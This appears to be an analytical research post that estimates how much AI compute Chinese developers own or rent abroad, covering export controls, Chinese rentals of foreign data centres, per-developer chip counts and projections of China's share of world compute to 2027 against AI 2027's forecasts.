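The rule also doesn't appear to cover Chinese companies renting chips located in the United States, because it controls chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that existing export controls don't clearly cover rented compute at all, which is why the bill would still matter. The November rule partly avoids this problem by regulating the chips instead of the cloud service.

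### What is known about particular data centres

The clearest case is a deal that Tencent made in December 2025. It agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 37,500 H100e, nearly 50 times the new threshold. For most of the other known arrangements, only the size of a loan is public, or not even that:

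| Chinese user | Supplier | What is public | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| ByteDance | Oracle, in Johor, Malaysia | No firm chip count | Unknown |
| ByteDance | Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | A $480 million loan under negotiation | At most about 21,000 from the loan |
| ByteDance and others | Bridge Data Centres, in Malaysia | A $6.6 billion loan under negotiation | Unknown |
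| Alibaba and others | Digital Halo, in Malaysia | A $372 million loan under negotiation | Unknown |
| Suspected Chinese customers | Megaspeed | 86,000 chips at sites Nvidia inspected | At most about 190,000 |

The loan figures come from *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal 2026). The 21,000 for Aolani is the number of H100e it could buy by spending the whole loan on servers at $23,000 per H100e, Dean's estimate of what Microsoft would pay in 2025. The same method wouldn't work for Bridge or Digital Halo because they are data-centre operators, which may be borrowing for the building and power supply while their tenants bring the chips.

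The Megaspeed figure assumes that the missing chips were as fast on average as the ones Nvidia found. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. There is no public figure for how many of Megaspeed's chips those companies used.

There are probably other cases like these. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the compute planned for South-East Asia under contracts of five to seven years. It also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

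### Estimates of the total

The lower estimate of 670,000 H100e comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which adds up rentals that journalists have reported. The post also calculates a ceiling, starting with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million. Subtracting the compute that leading US AI developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduces this to 9 million.

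That 9 million is the compute available to rent, so Chinese companies could use all of it only if the cloud companies had almost no other customers. According to the post, the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk estimates about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation assigns a range of sizes to each known cluster, and the largest uncertainty is over the one Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor. It adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based partly on tender documents, and multiplies the total to allow for rentals nobody has found. This multiplier may explain much of the difference between the two estimates. Both estimates also rely on many of the same press reports, so their rough agreement is little evidence of what the reports missed.

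Both estimates may include some chips that weren't yet running, because the press can report a cluster when the companies sign a contract, a year or more before anyone can use it.

A companion article in ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute from the work that its AI systems do:

1. Running models keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment.
2. Chips used for this work are busy only 55% of the time, so the work needs 431,000 H100e.
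3. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. If that is 20% of all the compute China has, the total is 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China comes to 1.8 million H100e, which would leave about 1 million for rental, as in the simulation. But this result depends almost entirely on the 20% figure. At 30%, the total would be 1.9 million, leaving almost nothing for rental. At 10%, it would be 5.6 million, leaving 3.8 million.

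The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The article defines the 20% as the share of chips working at a given moment, but applies it to the 558,000 figure, which already includes idle chips. Only about 270,000 H100e are working on average, including training. Dividing that by 20% gives less than 1.4 million, fewer than the chips counted inside China. The match with the simulation therefore looks like a coincidence.

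### Can Chinese developers train on rented chips?

Delays in communication between China and foreign data centres don't seem to prevent large-scale training, although ChinaTalk suggests they probably do. During a training run, the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre. Developers in Beijing need to send instructions and training data, but a fraction of a second's delay hardly matters for that. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in South-East Asia to train their latest language models.

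Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad could be a more serious obstacle for some projects. Even so, a count of China's training compute should include rented chips. They may be more useful for training than their H100e suggests, because many are Blackwells with Nvidia's full software support. But the chips that ByteDance rents to recommend videos to foreign users do little for a race to build AGI unless the company moves them to other work.

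### Testing the half-of-the-rest assumption

In the supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean assigned half of the "rest of the world" row to Chinese users. For the end of 2024, that gives:

½ × 9% × 8.5 million ≈ 380,000 H100e

Dean meant this to cover both rented and smuggled chips, so it should be compared with the sum of the two. There is no good estimate of rentals for 2024, and the Tencent deal came a year too late to provide one. The table below therefore uses a rough estimate, which assumes that rentals grew 3.3-fold in 2025, as fast as the world's stock of AI compute. For Dean's figure at the end of 2025, the table assumes that the row's share had fallen a third of the way from 9% to the 5% he projected for 2027.

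| H100e | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the rest of the world, from Dean's figures | 380,000 | 690,000 |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI's estimate | 160,000 | 660,000 |
| Rented chips | 200,000 to 310,000 | 670,000 to 1.03 million |
| Smuggled and rented together | 360,000 to 470,000 | 1.3 to 1.7 million |

Dean's assumption works well for 2024. Rentals may have grown faster than the world stock in 2025, but even if they grew fivefold that year, the 2024 total would be 290,000 to 360,000, not far below his figure.

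By the end of 2025, the same assumption gives only about half of the estimated total. It ties Chinese use to a category that Dean expected to shrink as a share of the world, while smuggling and rental both grew quickly. It also leaves out chips rented from American companies, including those in the Oracle cluster in Johor, which is probably the largest single rental. His figure for 2024 was therefore roughly right partly by luck, and an updated forecast should replace the assumed half with separate estimates for smuggling and rental.

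### What happens to rented chips in a crisis

Rented compute is the easiest part of China's total for another government to take away. By ChinaTalk's figures, losing all of it would cut the compute available to Chinese developers by 36%, from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. If American developers took over that 1 million H100e, the gap between the two countries would widen by 2 million.

Washington could prefer that Chinese companies rent chips rather than buy them, because a cloud company can close an account in a day, while a ban on new sales leaves chips already sold running. But Chinese developers make progress while they have access, and cutting them off later wouldn't undo it. They could also copy their trained models to China before losing access.

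The US government has more direct power over Oracle than over a Malaysian or Japanese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that data centres continuing large existing rentals without a licence will "face future export restrictions". A company that needs new chips to expand would take that seriously, but one satisfied with the chips it has might keep its Chinese customers.

Banks have reacted before the deadline. Loans to data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region had totalled more than $49 billion since 2023, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026). Faisal reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion now face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although nobody has reported a cancellation. Bankers in Singapore expect delays of six to twelve months for loans to buy AI chips. In early December, AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter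 bank scrutiny* (2026) reported that banks were still assessing whether borrowers would get the licences they need. The rule could slow the growth of rentals in 2027 even if the Commerce Department approves most applications.

A scenario that includes a confrontation between the US and Chinese governments needs one total for Chinese compute that includes chips rented abroad, for the years before the confrontation, and another that excludes them, for the period after it.

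### Avoiding double counting

Smuggling and rental estimates can include the same chips because some companies appear in both. For example, Epoch AI's smuggling estimate already allows for Megaspeed's missing chips, so a rental estimate should start from the 86,000 chips Nvidia found rather than everything Megaspeed imported.

The safest method is to classify each chip by where it is on a chosen date. A chip that is in China and got there illegally counts as smuggled, even if a cloud company there rents it out. A chip that is abroad and used by a Chinese company under contract counts as rented. H200s that Chinese companies buy under licence and keep outside the mainland count as legal sales.

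Adding up data centres, cloud companies and customers could also count one cluster three times, because one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent them. Bridge used to supply Megaspeed (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*), so some of Megaspeed's chips may have been in Bridge's buildings. Researchers can avoid double counting by counting only the chips each owner has, then using customers' contracts to work out what fraction Chinese companies rent.

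## Finding how much one developer can use in each country

The AI Futures Project gives the United States five times as much AI compute as China but a lead of only three to six months, because American companies split their compute among competing projects while China puts most of its own into one. For a race between two projects, the amount to compare is:

project's compute = world stock × national share × concentration

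Concentration is the fraction of a country's compute that one project can use. The AI Futures Project has China put 10 of its 15 percentage points into a single project. It expects the leading American company to have 15% to 20% of the world's compute. With Dean's world stock for the end of 2027, that gives:

| | World stock (H100e) | National share | Concentration | Project's compute (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
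| China | 100M | 15% | 67% | 10M |
| Leading American company | 100M | 75% | 20–27% | 15–20M |

The national gap of five to one shrinks to between 1.5 and two to one. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, so the gap can be converted into time:

years behind = log(ratio) ÷ log(3.4)

By this formula, a project with a fifth of the leader's compute is 16 months behind, one with half is seven months behind, and one with two thirds is four months behind. The AI Futures Project doesn't say that it calculated the lag this way, but the result is close to its figure of three to six months.

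Dean's own figures give a similar ratio, with 20% of world compute for the leading American company and 12% for Chinese work on AGI. He puts the share of China's compute devoted to AGI in 2024 at 20% in one place and 40% in another, so it is hard to tell how large a change he assumes from that starting point.

In *AI 2027*, China pools its compute by sending all its new chips to one giant site, the Centralized Development Zone. This could work fairly quickly. If China's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Dean expects for world compute, the site would have two thirds of the country's compute after about 17 months. At 1.6-fold a year, it would take 28 months.

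### The leading American developers

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together with Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, it had fewer than 4 million. Epoch AI has since published estimates for five developers. The last column divides them by the roughly 16 million H100e that were running at the time:

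| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01–2.55M | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84–1.72M | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61–1.64M | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62M | 0.55–0.70M | 4% |
| Total | 6.1M | – | 38% |

The OpenAI figure is probably the most reliable for a company that rents its chips, because OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity. To convert this power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier, and divides the power by the amount each type of chip needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million.

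The Anthropic figure is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year, which suggests a lower number. But cheaper chips or fast growth late in the year could explain the difference.

The estimates for Google and Meta depend on how each company divides its chips among different uses. Google allocates about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and both companies use a lot of compute to recommend videos and advertisements. Google owned three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but Google's AI lab may have had less than OpenAI.

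Dean's forecast for the leading American developer has been very accurate so far. He expected it to use 1.6 million H100e, or 9% of a world stock of 18 million, between July 2025 and February 2026.

OpenAI's share is probably rising. The company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. Epoch AI thinks this implies that OpenAI's compute will roughly quadruple again, to about 7 million H100e. If OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, its share will be 19% at the end of 2027, within the range that the AI Futures Project assumed.

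Developers can also rent compute from each other. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2.

### What individual Chinese developers have

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, because the group knows the American industry better. No comparable set of estimates exists for China, so the Chinese figures have to come from data-centre surveys, satellite images and leaks.

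ByteDance probably has the most compute of any Chinese developer. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a total capacity of over 24 GW, and finds that one company leases a fifth of that capacity. 凤凰网's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026) identifies the company as ByteDance and places it ahead of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei.

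But these are data centres of every kind. ByteDance's one-fifth share is 4.8 GW, enough to power about 2.3 million H100e of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk counted only 1.8 million H100e of AI chips in the whole country, so much of the space must hold ordinary servers or be empty.

A more cautious method is to assume that ByteDance also has a fifth of China's AI compute, or 360,000 H100e. ByteDance rents chips abroad too. If it uses half of the compute that Chinese companies rent there, its total is 700,000 to 870,000 H100e. The total could be as low as 360,000 if it rents almost nothing, or as high as 1.4 million if it rents all of that compute. Like Google and Meta, ByteDance needs many of these chips for recommendations.

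| Developer | H100e | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | About 800,000 | A fifth of the compute in China and half of foreign rentals |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | Probably under 360,000 each in China | Less data-centre capacity than ByteDance |
| Huawei | At least 81,000 | One site |
| DeepSeek | About 20,000 | Leaked minutes, July 2026 |

The DeepSeek figure comes from *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, by Zhang, who saw the minutes of an investor meeting. According to the minutes, which DeepSeek hasn't confirmed, most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. The AI Futures Project gave DeepSeek "barely" 1% of the world's compute in 2024. That would be about 85,000 H100e, so the estimate was probably much too high.

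Money also limits how much compute a developer can use. If DeepSeek spent all $7.4 billion from its May funding round on chips, it could buy about 320,000 H100e at the price Dean estimated for Microsoft in 2025. That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of power for computing equipment. The site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025 and 41,000 in May 2026, and should reach 104,000 this month and 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI uses satellite images to see which buildings are complete and whether their cooling fans are turning. The images can't show who uses the chips, and Huawei may rent many of them to other developers.

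Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If that refers to compute and to Horinger's present size, Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, which is plausible for a site expanding towards 1.4 million. If the 7% dates from before August, when Horinger was half its present size, Colossus 2 had only about 600,000.

### The comparison with dispersed and pooled compute

China's total was about 2.8 million H100e in early 2026, of which 1.8 million were inside the country. OpenAI's 1.74 million can be compared with single Chinese developers or with a pool of nearly everything:

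| Chinese project | H100e | OpenAI's compute as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Dispersed** | | |
| ByteDance, all uses | 800,000 | 2.2 |
| ByteDance, if half goes to frontier AI | 400,000 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 20,000 | 87 |
| **Pooled** | | |
| Two thirds of all Chinese compute | 1.9M | 0.9 |
| 90% of all Chinese compute | 2.5M | 0.7 |
| 90% of the compute inside China | 1.6M | 1.1 |

At the start of 2026, a Chinese project with 90% of the country's compute would have been about the same size as OpenAI after two adjustments. Without them, it would have been larger than any American developer. The first adjustment is for chips that Chinese companies hadn't installed yet, perhaps a fifth of China's total, because OpenAI's figure covers running chips. The second is for Huawei's chips, which do about half as much training work as their rated speed suggests. Together, they reduce the 2.5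 million to about 1.8 million, almost exactly what OpenAI had. This comparison is very uncertain, since ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for China's total.

The result also depends on American developers not pooling their compute. The five American developers together had 6.1 million H100e, more than twice the unadjusted Chinese pool. If OpenAI reaches 7 million by the end of 2026, China would need nearly 8 million in total to match it by pooling 90% of its compute.

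However, the ratio of two developers' compute isn't a reliable guide to how many years apart they are. By the formula above, DeepSeek would be more than three and a half years behind OpenAI, but according to the leaked minutes it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. A small developer can stay much closer to the leaders than you would expect from its compute, because their discoveries leak.

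### Technical limits on pooling

The 1.8 million H100e inside China are a mixture of very different chips. ChinaTalk's counts break down as follows:

| Chips in China | H100e | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 499,000 | 27% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips of several types | 452,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 12% |
| Nvidia A100, A800 and H800 | 217,000 | 12% |
| Other Chinese makers | 203,000 | 11% |
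| Huawei Ascend 910B | 202,000 | 11% |
| AMD | 22,000 | 1% |

Cunningham explains that chips from different makers can't easily work together on one training run because they use different software, connections and number formats. The largest group of identical chips is Huawei's 910C. If Huawei and its customers put all of them in one place, the cluster would be about the size of Anthropic's main campus in Indiana, which had 470,000 H100e of Amazon chips at the end of 2025.

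This limits the largest training run much more than it limits the whole project. In Dean's breakdown for late 2027, training runs take only 20% of a leading developer's compute, and a project can run its other work on whichever chips suit it. A pooled Chinese project could reserve its 910Cs for training and use its other chips for the rest.

Distance causes a similar problem, because chips in a training run must wait for one another's updates. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, ten thousand times as long as it takes to cross a 100-metre building. There is little public evidence of how well Chinese developers can train one model across distant sites.

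American developers have this problem too, but their sites are larger. Anthropic's Indiana campus had about 40% of the company's compute, while Horinger has only 5% of the compute in a hypothetical Chinese pool of 1.6 million H100e. Running that whole pool on one campus would take about 3.4 GW at Horinger's efficiency, 20 times Horinger's present power. Sending only new chips to a central site, as in *AI 2027*, avoids moving the old ones, but the site would still need the power.

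Finally, ChinaTalk estimates that about 431,000 H100e of the chips are busy serving customers. If those chips are all in China, about 1.4 million H100e are left, or 76% of the domestic total. Pooling two-thirds of the total would therefore not affect customers. Pooling 90% would leave only 180,000 H100e for customers, so companies would have to cut their services by more than half or run them on chips rented abroad. Demand is also growing quickly, and if it outpaces the supply of chips, the fraction available for pooling will shrink.

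OpenAI also has customers, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve them and the other half for research and training. Excluding compute used to serve customers on both sides, a Chinese pool would have had 1.4 million H100e, compared with about 900,000 at OpenAI. This comparison doesn't adjust for weaker or uninstalled chips.

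## Comparing the figures and projecting them to the end of 2027

At the end of 2025, China had about 10% of the world's AI compute inside its borders, and Chinese developers could use about 15%, including the chips they rented abroad. The second figure is close to what *AI 2027* assumed. By the end of 2027, China will probably have about three times as much compute but a smaller share, because the world total is growing faster.

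### Adding up China's share at the end of 2025

Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling cases equal roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million H100e, or 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's total to about 1.86 million, or 9.3%.

Two groups of chips are still missing. ChinaTalk counts about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chipmakers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Hygon, which Epoch AI's ownership data left out. Chinese companies were also renting between 670,000 and 1.03 million H100e abroad. The table uses the midpoint of 850,000 and shows how the uncertainty about smuggling affects each total:

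| Chips counted | Low smuggling (290,000) | Median (660,000) | High smuggling (1.6M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports and domestic chips | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 7.5% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Plus smaller Chinese chipmakers | 8.5% | 10.3% | 15% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 12.7% | 14.6% | 19% |

Smuggling accounts for most of the uncertainty about chips inside China. ChinaTalk gives ranges of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for legal imports and 560,000 to 1.1 million for domestic chips. If the errors in all three channels are independent, the combined range is about 8% to 15%, only slightly wider than the range from smuggling alone.

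The range for use is wider. ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e would be 9% to 24% of the world's compute. Its median of 2.8 million would be 14%, although the article calls it "about an eighth" (12.5%).

Other evidence supports a figure of about 10% inside China:

- The customs estimate is also about 10%, but it runs to mid-2026. By then China had probably added about 800,000 H100e, and sales trends suggest that the world total was about 33 million. The count by channel would then give China a little under 9%.
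- 何映辰 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips if each counts equally. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's counts come to about 3.7 million chips in China from the five largest designers, including smuggled ones. Those designers had shipped roughly 20 million worldwide, so the share is also 18%.
- A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. At 16-bit precision that is 1.59 million H100e. The count by channel gives 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 2.06 million with them.

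These checks aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data for many of its chip counts. The official figure is the most independent, but it is hard to interpret without knowing its precision.

### Why the cluster survey gives 15%

The cluster survey counts compute by location, so its 15% for China should be close to the 10% figure for compute inside the country. It matches the 15% figure for use only by coincidence.

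Part of the gap arises because the survey's figure is for May 2025 and China's share was falling. At the end of 2024, China had perhaps 760,000 H100e: 400,000 imported legally, 200,000 from Huawei (if most of its chips were 910Bs) and 160,000 smuggled. If the world stock grew 3.3-fold in 2025 to reach 20 million, it was about 6.1 million at the start of the year, and China had about 12% of it. China's share in May 2025 would have been around 11%.

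The survey also covers Google's TPUs poorly. Epoch AI estimates that Google had almost 4 million H100e of them, a fifth of the world total. If the survey missed all of them, an 11% share would look like 14%:

11% ÷ 0.8 ≈ 14%

The date and the missing TPUs could therefore explain nearly all of the gap. But the survey presumably also misses many smuggled chips, which would lower China's measured share, so there may be other errors in the opposite direction.

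### Checking *AI 2027*'s world total

Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, midway between Epoch AI's estimates of about 20 million sold and 16 million running.

He forecast 40 million for the end of 2026. The 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce in 2026 already add up to 43 million. A fuller count must also include other designers' chips. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100e. If first-quarter shipments matched the second quarter's and fourth-quarter shipments match the third's, Google's total for the year is 6 million. The estimates for AMD and Amazon start from the last quarter of 2025, when they shipped 226,000 and 221,000 H100e respectively, according to the data-visualisation site Voronoi.

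| Designer | H100e in 2026 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 15–23M | Epoch AI's estimate, in two units |
| Google | 6M | Second and third quarters |
| AMD and Amazon | 2M | Rate in late 2025 |
| Huawei | 0.9M | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Total | 24–32M | |

The range for Nvidia comes from the choice of unit. Epoch AI's figure of 23 million is based on total processing performance, the same rating used in Dean's forecast. This rating gives Nvidia's newest chips a higher count because they are especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. A B300 counts as 3.4 H100e by that measure and about 2.5 at 8 bits, the precision used for the stock estimate of 20 million. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips counted as 2.5 H100e, the total would be 15 million. Rubin chips would raise that total, but Epoch AI reports that Nvidia hadn't recorded any Rubin sales by July.

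This puts the world stock at 44 to 52 million H100e at the end of 2026. Projecting from sales growth gives a similar total of 53 million. The designers in Voronoi's chart shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and by You's estimate, quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year. Four more quarters at that rate would add 33 million.

A round figure of 50 million is accurate enough for comparing countries. Dean's forecast of about 40 million is more fairly compared with the 52 million figure, and is about a quarter too low. But if chips again take about three months to install, only around 40 million of the 50 million will be running, which would match his forecast.

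These sales estimates don't fit the 44 million H100e that Liang's data-centre figures imply for July 2026. Reaching that total would have taken sales of 24 million H100e in six months, but the trend implies 13 million. A July total of about 33 million therefore seems more likely. Some of the 12 million H100e that Liang counts in large data centres may still have been under construction.

### Checking *AI 2027*'s share for China

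Dean's figure for Chinese use was about right for 2025, partly because two errors cancelled out. He put the share of the world's compute held by China's four largest technology companies at 8% to 9%, while all Chinese companies together had 5% to 6% from legal purchases and domestic chips. He also underestimated smuggling and rental.

To extend the comparison to the end of 2026, the year's new chips have to go on top of the 2.06 million H100e that China already had:

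| | H100e |
| --- | --- |
| In China at the end of 2025 | 2.06M |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.88M |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 0.22M |
| Smuggled chips | 0.4M |
| Legal H200s | 0.06M |
| In China at the end of 2026 | 3.6M |
| Rented abroad | 1.7M |
| Available to Chinese developers | 5.3M |

The smuggling figure is a little below the 2025 rate because the sharp rise in mainland prices suggests that fewer chips were smuggled in. The rental figure is based on a guess that rentals doubled in 2026, which would be slower growth than that of the world stock. No count has tested this guess.

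| | *AI 2027* | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18M | 20M sold, 16M running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40M | 50M sold, about 40M running |
| Chinese use, end of 2025 | 13–14% | 14.6% |
| Chinese use, end of 2026 | 13–14% | 10.6% |
| Chinese use in H100e, end of 2026 | 5.2–5.6M | 5.3M |

*AI 2027* may be almost exactly right about how much compute Chinese developers have at the end of 2026 but overestimate their share of world AI compute by three percentage points.

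### How China's share can fall while its stock grows

By these estimates, the compute available to Chinese developers grew by more than 80% in 2026, from 2.9 to 5.3 million H100e. Their share still fell by four points, because they got only 8% of the year's new compute. The general rule is:

new share = (old share + growth × share of new compute) ÷ (1 + growth)

Here growth is the new compute divided by the old stock. The world stock went from 20 to 50 million H100e, so growth was 1.5:

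(14.6% + 1.5 × 8%) ÷ 2.5 = 10.6%

A country keeps its share only if it gets the same share of new chips as it has of existing ones. To stay at 14.6%, China would have had to add 4.4 million H100e in 2026, but it added about 2.4 million.

Fast growth also makes past advantages fade quickly. If the world's stock of AI compute grows by 150% a year, a country's share at the end of the year depends 40% on its share at the start and 60% on its share of the compute added during the year. A large legal purchase of chips in one year therefore adds much less to a country's share two years later, unless the country keeps buying.

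### Three cases for the end of 2027

The same approach gives China's share at the end of 2027:

share = (S + D + M + L + R) ÷ W

S is the stock of AI compute in China at the end of 2026. D, M and L are the domestic, smuggled and legally imported chips that China adds in 2027. R is the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad at the end of 2027, and W is the world stock.

The table uses two values for W, Dean's 100 million and a figure of 125 million that assumes sales grow 2.5-fold, from 30 million in 2026 to 75 million in 2027. Epoch AI's projections for Nvidia support the larger value. They imply that Nvidia will make about 100 million H100e in 2028, so steady growth from 23 million in 2026 would mean 48 million in 2027. If the other designers' output grows 2.5-fold, the world total would be about 120 million.

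| Million H100e | Tight controls | Recent rates | Large legal sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In China at the end of 2026 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Huawei in 2027 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Smuggled chips | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal imports | 0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Rented abroad | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Share of 100M | 4.6% | 8.7% | 11.7% |
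| Share of 125M | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

In the **tight controls** scenario, smuggling stops, the United States refuses licences for rentals, and Huawei can use only Chinese memory. Epoch AI expects Chinese high-bandwidth memory to be enough for 120,000 H100e in 2026 and 1 million in 2028, so 350,000 is a reasonable estimate for 2027. Chips with slower Chinese memory add another 400,000 H100e, about as many as in 2026.

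Estimates of Chinese production differ a lot, but this hardly affects China's share in this case. IFP calculated that a million chips, mostly H200s, would be about four times what China could make in 2026, which implies that China could make roughly 250,000 H100e that year. If it made only that much in 2027, its share of 100 million H100e would be 3.9% instead of 4.6%.

In the **recent rates** case, smuggling continues at about its 2025 level and Huawei still gets some foreign memory. Huawei's 1.5 million H100e is midway between McGuire's median and high cases for 2027, about 1 million and 2 million. Rentals grow by the same amount as in 2026, and legal imports consist of a few hundred thousand workstation cards.

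**Large legal sales.** This is the same as the second case, except that Nvidia also sells China 3 million H200s.

Events since November 2026 point to a result between the first two cases. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s, and large rentals will need licences from February. Nothing so far suggests that either smuggling or rental will stop completely.

### What it would take to hold 15%

Chinese developers could use about 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, slightly more than Dean expected. To keep that share, they would need at least 15 million H100e at the end of 2027:

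| World stock | 15% of it | To add in 2026 and 2027 | Left to add in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100M | 15M | 12.1M | 9.7M |
| 125M | 18.8M | 15.9M | 13.5M |

The remaining 9.7 million H100e is 11 times what Huawei makes in 2026 and more than three times the H200 sales in the third case. Even Dean's 13% would require adding 7.7 million H100e in 2027. *AI 2027* has no obvious source for those chips if legal sales remain blocked, though its story doesn't depend on numbers this precise.

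### McGuire's case of three million H200s

McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 3 million would have been about 9% of the computing power Nvidia made in 2026. That would have been a smaller part of its business than China was before export controls, when it provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue.

If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had divided the chips equally, each would have had 750,000 in the first year. McGuire points out that a data centre with that many would be nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote. After two years each would have had 1.9 million chips, or slightly more H100e than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

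The first year's sales mostly didn't happen. Adding both years to the "recent rates" case shows what they would have done:

8.7M + 7.5M = 16.2M H100e

That is 16% of 100 million, or 13% of 125 million. Large legal sales in both years would therefore have been enough to reach *AI 2027*'s share, but sales of 3 million in 2027 alone would not.

At the reported price of $27,000 each, 3 million H200s would cost $81 billion, which Chinese companies might struggle to pay. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expects this to rise to nine times by 2027. But McGuire thinks Chinese budgets are low mainly because the companies can't get the chips, in which case they would spend more if sales opened. Beijing's approvals may limit purchases more than budgets do, since the most it reportedly considered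 approving was fewer than 200,000 chips.

New production for China would also reduce American supply. Based on IFP's figures for memory, making 3 million new H200s could leave American buyers with about 5 million fewer H100e. The world total would fall by 2 million H100e, which would have little effect on China's share but would reduce the American lead.

McGuire's percentages also imply a much larger world total than the totals above. He puts 4.5 million H200s at about 3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027, and Huawei's 2 million H100e at about 2%. Allowing for rounding, both percentages can be right only if Nvidia makes around 130 million H100e that year. Epoch AI expects less than that even in 2028. If McGuire is right, the world stock would be at least 180 million H100e, and China's share at recent rates would be under 5%.

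### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time in the "recent rates" case, with a world stock of 100 million unless the table gives another, produces these ranges:

| Input | Range | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 sales in 2027 | 0 to 4.5M | 8.7–13.2% |
| Rented compute | 0 to 4.3M | 6.1–10.4% |
| World stock | 100M to 125M | 7.0–8.7% |
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6M | 8.3–9.6% |
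| Huawei's output in 2027 | 1M to 2M | 8.2–9.2% |

(The 4.3 million is what Chinese companies would rent if they kept the same share of the world's compute as at the end of 2025.)

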